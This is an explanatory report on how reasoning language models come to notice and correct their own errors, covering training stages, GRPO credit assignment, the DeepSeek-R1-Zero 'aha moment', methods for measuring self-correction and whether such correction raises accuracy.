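# What Makes Reasoning Models Notice and Correct Their Own Errors: Training Stages, Network Components and Scale

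## Self-correction in reasoning models and how such models are trained

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were the first widely known examples. The model often stops partway through a trace, checks an earlier step and changes it. Self-correction means that a model fixes its own error without outside feedback, in this report usually within one solution. Researchers have not settled whether self-correction comes from the text a model first learns from, the worked solutions it later imitates, the rewards it receives for correct answers, or its size and design.

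Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. It finds 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and adds them to get 70. It then writes, "Wait, 10 is a multiple of both, so I have counted some numbers twice." The model subtracts the ten multiples of 10 and gives the correct answer, 60. "Wait" is a revision marker here, a word or phrase that often opens a re-check.

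In the line about counting twice, the model registers that 70 may be wrong, which is monitoring. In the subtraction, it acts on what it registered, which is control. Both terms come from research on human memory by Nelson and Narens (1990), who divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level above it. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries adjustments back down. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on this scheme, stresses that either can occur without the other. In the counting problem, a model could remark on the double count and still answer 70 (monitoring without control), or redo every calculation whether or not anything looked wrong (control without monitoring). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities for assessing AI, also lists noticing errors and correcting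 them as separate abilities.

Experiments on language models have found this kind of separation. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The confidence these models stated while working did not reflect their reasoning errors, yet they could repair an error once the experimenters had located it and flagged it as uncertain. Because the models did not have to notice the error themselves, the experiment isolates control. It does not show whether the models had an internal signal of the error that was missing from their stated confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) places the weakness in control instead. In its method, a model predicts before each problem whether it will know the answer, and a separately learned rule uses that prediction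 to govern the attempts. The studies may disagree because the first looked for monitoring of errors during the work, while the second used a forecast made before the work began.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found that many papers apply "metacognition" to any reflection on an output followed by revision. "Self-monitoring" is narrower and refers to a model detecting, in its output or only internally, that its own reasoning may be wrong.

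### The training pipeline

Developers train a reasoning model in stages, each starting from the weights of the previous stage. Most companies publish little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which someone makes a mistake and fixes it, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

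Mid-training keeps the same objective but shifts the data towards mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning traces. Olmo 3's developers created a synthetic dataset to teach seven abilities, including self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, generated the traces for tasks such as debugging a program. Further training on long documents then raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, which long traces need. The resulting base model has already been trained on many written examples of backtracking.

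Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce given solutions token by token. Olmo 3's SFT examples are mostly long reasoning traces generated by other reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After this stage, the model writes its own trace before answering, in a style close to those models', including their habits of re-checking.

Preference training shifts a model's probability from the worse to the better of two responses to the same prompt. To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the worse from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Further imitation of the larger model's traces had made Olmo 3 worse at this stage, but it improved when traces from that model were paired with the smaller model's poor responses.

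Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model problems and a means of checking answers, but no written solutions. The model samples its own solutions, and a program checks them by comparing the final answer with a reference for mathematics or by running tests for code. Olmo 3's version also includes instruction-following prompts with automatic checks, and chat prompts that another language model grades. The training changes the probability of text the model could already produce.

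The amounts below are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The last column gives its percentage score on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition.

| Stage | What goes in | What the training favours | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources | Predicting the next token | – |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, later merged | Predicting the next token | – |
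| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Predicting the next token | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million worked examples | Reproducing the example | 66.2 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of responses | The better response of each pair | 70.7 |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts | Responses that pass a check | 72.5 |

An RLVR run of 2,300 steps instead of 750 brought the score to 78.1. All these figures count correct final answers, so they do not show how often the model caught a mistake on the way to one.

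This order is common but not universal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence and ends with on-policy distillation, in which teacher models guide the student on text the student has written. Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply RLVR directly to the base model, which is called zero-RL.

### How GRPO assigns credit

Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each problem the model writes a group of G solutions, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then scores every solution against its own group:

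A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of solution i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, the model might sample four solutions to the earlier counting problem. One double-counts, repairs the error and answers 60, while the other three leave the error in and answer 70. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The repaired solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the repaired solution more probable and those of the other three less probable. If all four solutions were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

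The algorithm limits how far training moves the model in two ways. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the solution's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and clips that ratio so that moving too far in a single step doesn't improve the objective further. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

The advantage of 1.73 applies to the whole repaired solution, including the tokens containing the mistake. The formula also gives a repaired solution no more credit than a clean one. If one of the three failures had reached 60 directly, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both correct solutions would get an advantage of 1. RLVR with a reward for the final answer therefore encourages self-correction only to the extent that traces containing it end correctly more often than other traces sampled for the same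 problem.

### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The debate over where self-correction comes from began with a zero-RL experiment described in DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO with no supervised fine-tuning. Under the template, the model had to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled solutions apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response grew steadily longer.

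This model is called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the preprint shows part of one trace from an intermediate version of it. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares twice and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. After some omitted lines, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink, and as an aha moment for the researchers too. However, the printed algebra, including the fourth-degree equation, is correct. After the interruption the model begins the same squaring again, so the excerpt shows it rechecking its work but not correcting a mistake.

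The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement that explains the measurement behind the claim. Three human experts listed ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

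DeepSeek measured vocabulary, length and accuracy, and inferred from them that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop reflection and verification by itself. The word list is a rough measure, since "but" and "however" also appear in reasoning that reconsiders nothing. The supplement describes a count and mentions no adjustment for length, and longer responses would contain more of these words even at a constant rate. A change in the response limit could also explain the timing of "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the preprint attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. Whether the reflective passages contributed to the accuracy is a separate, disputed question.

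### Created, amplified or revealed

When a behaviour appears during a training stage, the stage may have created it, amplified it or revealed it. The stage created the behaviour if the earlier model could not produce it at all, and amplified it if the earlier model produced it rarely. It may also have revealed an ability the earlier model already had, by changing the format or circumstances in which the model writes. Researchers can test for this last possibility by changing the prompt without changing the weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base answered questions more readily, without further training, when a template framed them as a conversation.

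DeepSeek's account of its training data suggests that reinforcement learning at least partly amplified self-correction already present in the base model. The supplement states that the pretraining data included a large volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. It adds that this exposure lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found phrases such as "wait" in the base model's output before any reinforcement learning.

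GRPO's formula also supports this, because only solutions that the model samples can receive an advantage. But even a very rare behaviour can be sampled during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in all. If the base model made a certain kind of repair once in 10,000 solutions, that repair would have appeared about 500 times even if training had never made it more common. A researcher who read 500 responses from the base model would probably not have seen the repair, and might have concluded that reinforcement learning created it.

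The evidence is divided on whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts per problem, which suggests that the training uncovers abilities already present. It also cites work in which trained models find solutions that the base model does not. One proposed explanation for both findings is that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only where earlier training has supplied the component skills. Most of this research scores final answers, so it is only indirect evidence about self-correction.

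### Why a correlate is not a cause

Comparing finished models does little to separate these possibilities. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 after R1-Zero, using more training stages. DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on a small set of traces, some of them corrected output from R1-Zero, and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned the original base model afresh on these and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

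DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 Think 32B differ in size (671 billion versus 32 billion parameters), amount of pretraining data (14.8 trillion versus 5.5 trillion tokens), and the order and content of their later training stages. If one model corrected its errors more often, any or several of these differences could be the reason. The models are also not independent, since some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning traces came from DeepSeek-R1.

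Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences but not all. The larger Olmo 3 base model had twice as much long-context training as the smaller, so a gap between them can't be attributed to size alone. Successive checkpoints of a single model share the same size and pretraining, but each new stage adds new prompts, a new objective and more training at once, and any of these could cause a change in behaviour.

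Evidence that a training ingredient causes self-correction requires two training runs that differ only in that ingredient. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards instead of rewards for correctness. Benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which links the usual gains to what the reward measures, though the experiment tested accuracy and not the repair of errors. In another comparison, they applied reinforcement learning to two early base models with different mid-training data. They report that the model with too little reasoning data did not start backtracking or verifying its answers, which they inferred from its responses not growing longer.

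## How self-correction is measured

Response length, which Ettinger and colleagues relied on, is a poor measure of checking because responses can grow for other reasons. When Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses grew longer but filled with incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Researchers can measure self-correction more directly by counting revision markers, having a second model label the behaviour, recording answers that change between right and wrong, or planting an error in a solution and observing how the model continues.

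### Counts of revision markers

A program can easily count a fixed list of words in millions of traces, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number, but that number depends heavily on the list. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. One of them, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" several hundred times as often as with "wait". Counting only "wait" would put it near the bottom of a ranking, while DeepSeek's ten-word list, which includes "but", would probably put it near the top.

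Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length, but sampling settings still affect the rate. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 1.0, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrote "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens before zero-RL and 12.4 times after it. At 0.6, the base model's rate was almost the same (5.1), but the trained model's rose to 76.5, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. Kou and colleagues therefore compare rates only within one series of checkpoints at fixed settings.

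*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) fixed its list of phrases before generating any results, so the researchers could not pick the phrases that gave the most striking trend. They had not yet compared the phrase counts with hand labels, so they use them only to compare experimental conditions.

Even that use assumes that a word serves the same purpose in each condition. Kou and colleagues examined one problem that three Olmo 3 checkpoints all solved, in traces of similar length. "Wait" appeared 10 times in the base model's trace, 16 times in the trace from partway through zero-RL, and 36 times in the final model's trace. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"). The final model also used it to restate values that were already correct ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

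Keyword counts also miss checks that use other words. Zeng and colleagues tracked seven keywords, including "wait", "recheck" and "try again", while DeepSeek-Math-7B went through zero-RL. The keywords stayed rare, but labels from GPT-4o showed a clear rise in reasoning behaviours such as verification. In one trace, the trained model was asked to factor 10x² − x − 24, and it proposed two pairs of coefficients, multiplied out both and discarded the pair that did not reproduce the expression, without using any of the seven keywords.

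### Labels from a judge model

A judge model is a language model that reads a trace and labels what happens in it. It can detect a check however it is worded, but its labels depend on its instructions. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told the same model, "Be conservative; these events are rare." They counted a reasoning shift only if the trace contained both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan, and they treated doubtful cases as no shift. Under these rules, 6.31% of more than a million traces contained a shift.

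*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting any revision of an earlier step or claim as self-correction. GPT-4o found it in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark. The two studies' percentages therefore measure different things, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so the definitions do not account for the whole gap.

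A judge can also give credit for a correction that never happened. Zeng and colleagues present a DeepSeek-Math-7B trace as an example of backtracking. The problem involves three consecutive multiples of 3 and four consecutive multiples of 4, and the model correctly works out that the unknown is 27. It then lists the multiples of 4 as 16, 20, 24 and 28, when they should be 48, 52, 56 and 60. A check against the problem's conditions fails. The model writes "Let's try again", averages two of the multiples of 3 and answers 27. The answer is right and the model noticed a problem, but it never corrected the list. The trace is also a weak example of what keyword searches miss, because "try again" was one of the seven keywords.

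### A judge that reversed the trend

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's. Raw agreement can look impressive when corrections are rare, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Two labellers who each marked 10% of steps as corrections at random would agree on 82% of steps (0.9² + 0.1²). If their observed agreement were 85%, kappa would be only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

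Kou and colleagues tested two judges in a blind audit of 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence through discussion. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise something, weighted to account for how the researchers chose the sample.

| Labeller | Base model | Late zero-RL checkpoint | Kappa with the panel |
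|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

The human labels show revision becoming much more common during training. Qwen2.5-7B's labels show it halving, because that judge marked far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. The other judge's labels followed the human trend. The two judges' kappas differ little, so a researcher could not have told from kappa alone that one of them would reverse the result. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human figure at the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so the audit gives only a rough idea of how much revision increased. It does show that a judge with respectable overall agreement can get the direction of the change wrong.

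Agreement also varied with the task. In a separate audit of 59 sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's kappa was only 0.19, partly because revisions were rare. In a third audit, which covered 40 passages that followed an inserted word such as "Wait", kappa was 0.3, and the judge found only 26.8% of the revisions the panel had identified.

### How other studies check their judges

Some validations compare models only with one another. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that every pair among three large models and a keyword method agreed on more than 85% of steps. This figure is not corrected for chance, and if most steps contain neither reflection nor backtracking, much of the agreement would occur by chance. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 among three small judge models, whose majority vote decided each label.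 They disagreed most about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed strategy, a distinction any study of self-correction needs. One of the three was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the model that reversed the trend for Kou and colleagues. The other two judges can outvote it when it is wrong, but not if one of them makes the same mistake.

Comparisons with people give stronger evidence, though their tasks differ in difficulty. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), two people read a total of 60 traces, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.71 on whether a trace contained any backtracking, which is easier to decide than where each correction occurs. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal states to encourage backtracking. The judge matched human annotators 83% of the time on whether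 the altered output showed more backtracking than the original. Because they were comparing two outputs, neither the judge nor the annotators had to decide what counts as a correction in a single trace.

Nyandwi and colleagues report the highest figure, a kappa of 0.90 from a manual check of 120 traces. This figure pools six behaviours, so it does not show how reliable the self-correction label is. For self-correction alone, GPT-4o's kappa with three other judge models ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to each problem while labelling. A judge with this information may be less likely to label a revision as a correction when the final answer is wrong, which could bias Behavioral Lift, the study's measure of how accuracy differs between traces with and without a behaviour.

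The judge used by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro agreed with the majority of human labellers with a kappa of 0.79, but it received only the first 4,096 characters of each trace. This matters little for the models they trained on mathematics, whose responses were limited to 750 tokens, but it could hide later shifts in longer traces.

### Flip rates

Flip rates are based on comparing answers, so they don't depend on wording. When the model in the counting problem changes its answer from 70 to the correct 60, that is a wrong-to-right flip. Changing a right answer to a wrong one is a right-to-wrong flip. A change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two, so accuracy stays the same if a model corrects many answers and spoils just as many.

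In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models to review their earlier answers for up to five rounds. When the models wrote free-form answers, the early rounds fixed many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a fixed list, they rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. In both formats, accuracy usually levelled off after a round or two. Because every round began with a request to review, the experiment doesn't measure how often models correct themselves unprompted.

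The number of flips in each direction depends partly on the starting accuracy. In one experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer mathematics problems and then try again with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Over 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong-to-right flips and 23,500 right-to-wrong flips. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and turned about 23% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy rose because about 217,000 of the first answers were wrong and only 103,000 were right.

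The same calculation gives worse results for cryptic crosswords. Accuracy rose by 0.45 percentage points, but the model changed about 62% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 7% of its wrong answers.

Some flips happen because the model samples a new answer. If the second attempt were only another draw from the same distribution, wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong flips would be about equally common, so chance does not explain the gain in mathematics. An experiment would need a second attempt without the instruction to reconsider to measure how much of the gain comes from that instruction. A second attempt can also score higher by fixing an answer's format without changing its reasoning, as the section on model size discusses.

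Counting flips within a single solution misses any correction the model makes before it first states an answer. For example, a model may repair an error in step three and first give an answer at step ten. Nyandwi and colleagues use the recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one reasoning failure that still end in a correct answer, which can include such cases. But their list of failures includes the "lucky guess", defined as a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning, so every trace with that label counts as a recovery, even if the model repaired nothing.

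### The injected-error test

In an injected-error test, the experimenter knows where the error is. Kou and colleagues took a correct partial solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a revision marker such as "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is the share of erroneous versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of correct versions followed by one. The false-alarm rate is needed because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate.

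Two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combine these rates:

d' = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. In the usual interpretation, each step produces some amount of evidence of an error, and the observer flags the step when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence after an error and after a correct step, and it is zero if the observer flags both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A high value means that the observer needs strong evidence to flag a step, and a low or negative value means that weak evidence is enough.

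For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of erroneous versions and 19.9% of correct ones:

d' = z(0.471) − z(0.199) = −0.073 − (−0.845) ≈ 0.77

c = −½[−0.073 + (−0.845)] ≈ 0.46

After zero-RL on mathematics, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%:

d' = z(0.737) − z(0.254) = 0.634 − (−0.662) ≈ 1.30

c = −½[0.634 + (−0.662)] ≈ 0.01

Kou and colleagues report a d' of 1.29. The small difference comes from rounding and a standard correction they apply to the rates. Error detection separated erroneous from correct steps better than before, but it also became more likely to flag steps in general, including correct ones.

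A lower threshold cannot explain the whole change. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while false alarms rose to 25.4%, the formulas would give a hit rate of about 54%, almost 20 points below the actual rate. Kou and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as training made it more common, and this result contradicts that prediction.

A single "wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in twenty contained an error, about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with about 11% of the base model's.

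The pattern was similar when the researchers counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually". Sensitivity (d') rose from 0.57 to 1.09, and the criterion (c) fell from 0.11 to −0.24. Reinforcement learning had less effect on Olmo 3 models that had already had supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, d' for any marker rose from 0.82 to 1.02 and c fell from −0.14 to −0.19. In the 32-billion-parameter version, d' fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and c rose from −0.20 to −0.05. Each series comes from a single training run, so another run of the same recipe might give different values.

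### Planted errors and a model's own errors

The test covers only arithmetic errors that the experimenters inserted, and a model may respond differently to its own mistakes. A model's own error is usually fairly probable under the model, given the preceding text. An inserted error may be very improbable, which could be enough to prompt a "wait". The misunderstanding that causes a model's mistake can also keep the model from detecting it. For example, a model counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of 2 or 5 may add 50 and 20 to get 70, counting the multiples of both twice. Rechecking the addition would not reveal this error, but it could easily reveal a slip in the sum.

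Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on who appears to have written it, since some models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output (the self-correction blind spot, covered under supervised fine-tuning).

Errors collected from a model's own solutions are more realistic but harder to compare across models. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* sampled eight responses per problem from two models and kept the incorrect ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this gave 495 wrong responses from R1-Llama-8B but only 141 from Qwen3-8B. The stronger model's errors probably come from harder problems, so a lower repair rate on them would not show that it is worse at self-correction. Keeping only responses with wrong final answers also leaves out every mistake that the model made and then fixed, and these are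 the successes such a study is meant to count.

A fairer comparison would test every model on the same set of errors, collected from several models, and report separately how each model handles its own errors.

### Corrections without a marker

A model can also correct itself silently. Suppose a partial solution to the counting problem ends with the total of 70, and the model continues, "Subtracting the ten multiples of 10 gives 60." The model has repaired the error, but a test that searches for "wait" would miss the correction. A model might even write 12 × 7 = 94 and use 84 in the next line without comment. A judge might spot that repair by following the arithmetic closely, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's method would exclude it from the start because the method requires a cue word. They acknowledge that this makes their estimates conservative.

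Sometimes a model writes "wait", checks the wrong step and carries on without fixing the error. The injected-error test of Kou and colleagues counts this as a hit, because it measures only whether the model signals a problem. A higher d' is therefore evidence that a model is better at flagging its errors in writing, but only weak evidence that it is better at correcting them. If a model detects an error internally but neither mentions nor repairs it, none of these methods will reveal the detection, and researchers have to examine the network's internal states.

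### What a sound measurement reports

A study that starts from known errors can measure both detection and repair by reporting four outcomes: the model flags the error and repairs it, flags it without repairing it, repairs it without flagging it, or does neither. The study should also include matching solutions without errors, and report how often the model flags an error that isn't there and how often it changes a correct step into a wrong one. Otherwise, a model that rewrites everything would appear good at self-correction.

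The study should also state where the errors came from, what kinds they were, and how far the model could continue before the experimenters recorded a miss. If a judge assigns the labels, people who cannot see its decisions should label a sample from every model or checkpoint in the comparison, since a pooled kappa can hide a bias towards one of them. A study that counts flips should report how many answers were initially right and how many were wrong, and include a control in which the model simply answers again. A study that counts markers should report the full word list, the sampling settings and the share of responses cut off by the length limit. For claims about a training method, the margin of error has to include variation between training runs as well as between samples from one finished model.

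## Whether visible self-correction leads to more correct answers

A model that flags more of its errors does not necessarily solve more problems. Two studies from 2026 compared traces that contain a correction with traces that don't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces with a reasoning shift were less accurate than others, while Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces with self-correction were more accurate.

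### Lower accuracy after a reasoning shift

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied GRPO to three models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,000 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B for 500. Every 50 steps they sampled eight solutions to each test problem at each of four temperatures. The smallest model had separate runs for mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. The larger models did only mathematics.

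The table gives their results on MATH-500. The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for problem difficulty, so it approximates comparing traces of the same problem.

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Gap in points | Gap on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
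| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Much of the raw accuracy gap arises because shifts are more common on hard problems. Comparing traces of the same problem removes more than half of the gap for the smallest model and more than three quarters for Qwen2.5-7B, but traces with shifts are still less often correct.

The results pooled across tasks are harder to interpret. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. But about 83% of its shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where it solved almost nothing with or without one. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), although the difference between traces for the same clue was only about 3 points and could be due to chance.

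Shifts did not become more useful as training went on. However, the training changed these models only modestly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 31% to 35%, and its training run was about a tenth as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which took 10,400 steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

The researchers also searched for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. A case counted only if all earlier checkpoints had failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and if traces with a shift did better than the checkpoint's average. With the thresholds they selected for mathematics, they found at most 92 such cases among 16,000 problem-checkpoint pairs at any temperature. Most pairs could not have qualified, though, because with eight samples per pair and a shift rate of about 2%, at most one pair in six would contain a shift.

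DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on MATH-500, where its accuracy was 20.4% in traces with a shift and 54.3% in traces without one. DeepSeek reported 97.3% for R1 on this benchmark, so the model was probably not working normally here. The mathematics prompt included an instruction to stay within 750 tokens, far fewer than R1 often uses.

### Behavioral Lift

Nyandwi and colleagues labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models handle only text and seven also read images. Most came in pairs from the same family, with a "thinking" version trained to write long reasoning traces and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions more directly. For each of nine behaviours, the researchers calculated Behavioral Lift:

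Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

In the text models, 71.3% of traces with self-correction ended correctly, compared with 58.9% of those without it, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. This difference doesn't show that self-correction caused the correct answers.

To reduce the influence of problem difficulty, the researchers also sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. They then compared traces with and without each behaviour on the same problem. The last two columns give the differences.

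| Behaviour | Share of MATH-500 traces, thinking / instruct | Lift, all text models | Same problem, thinking | Same problem, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% / 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% / 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed doubt | 43.5% / 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% / 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

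Confidence calibration here means matching expressed certainty to the strength of the reasoning. Thinking models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt far more often than instruct models, but they are no better calibrated. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mostly amplifies behaviours that are weakly linked to correct answers. The ranking was similar for seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where self-correction had a lift of 14.1 points.

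The calibration figure is less informative than it looks, because the judge, GPT-4o, saw the correct answer while labelling. Its labels nearly matched whether the answer was right, with 84.7% of correct text traces marked as calibrated but only 0.6% of incorrect ones. Under the study's definition, a trace that reasons poorly and sounds unsure is well calibrated. About 31% of the incorrect traces expressed doubt, so many more of them should have been labelled calibrated.

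The researchers defend the label by noting that the judge called only 3.4% of lucky guesses calibrated, although their answers were correct. But the same judge, with the same access to the answer, also decided which traces were lucky guesses. Experiments that train models to be calibrated are a better test of whether calibration improves accuracy.

A prompt telling Qwen3-4B's thinking version to voice doubt at every step raised the share of MATH-500 traces with doubt from 55.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. A second prompt, which encouraged calibration, relevant knowledge and awareness of missing information, raised accuracy to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the MMLU-Pro questions. Each prompt changed several things at once, but the first result shows that making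 a model sound more doubtful can make it less accurate.

### Recovery Rate

If self-correction helps, it should help most after a reasoning failure. The study's Recovery Rate is the share of traces with such a failure that still end correctly. On MATH-500, it was 40.8% for thinking models and 17.8% for instruct models. On LogiQA2, which tests the logic of short arguments, instruct models had the higher rate, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for thinking models. Across all traces with a failure, those that contained self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly than those that didn't.

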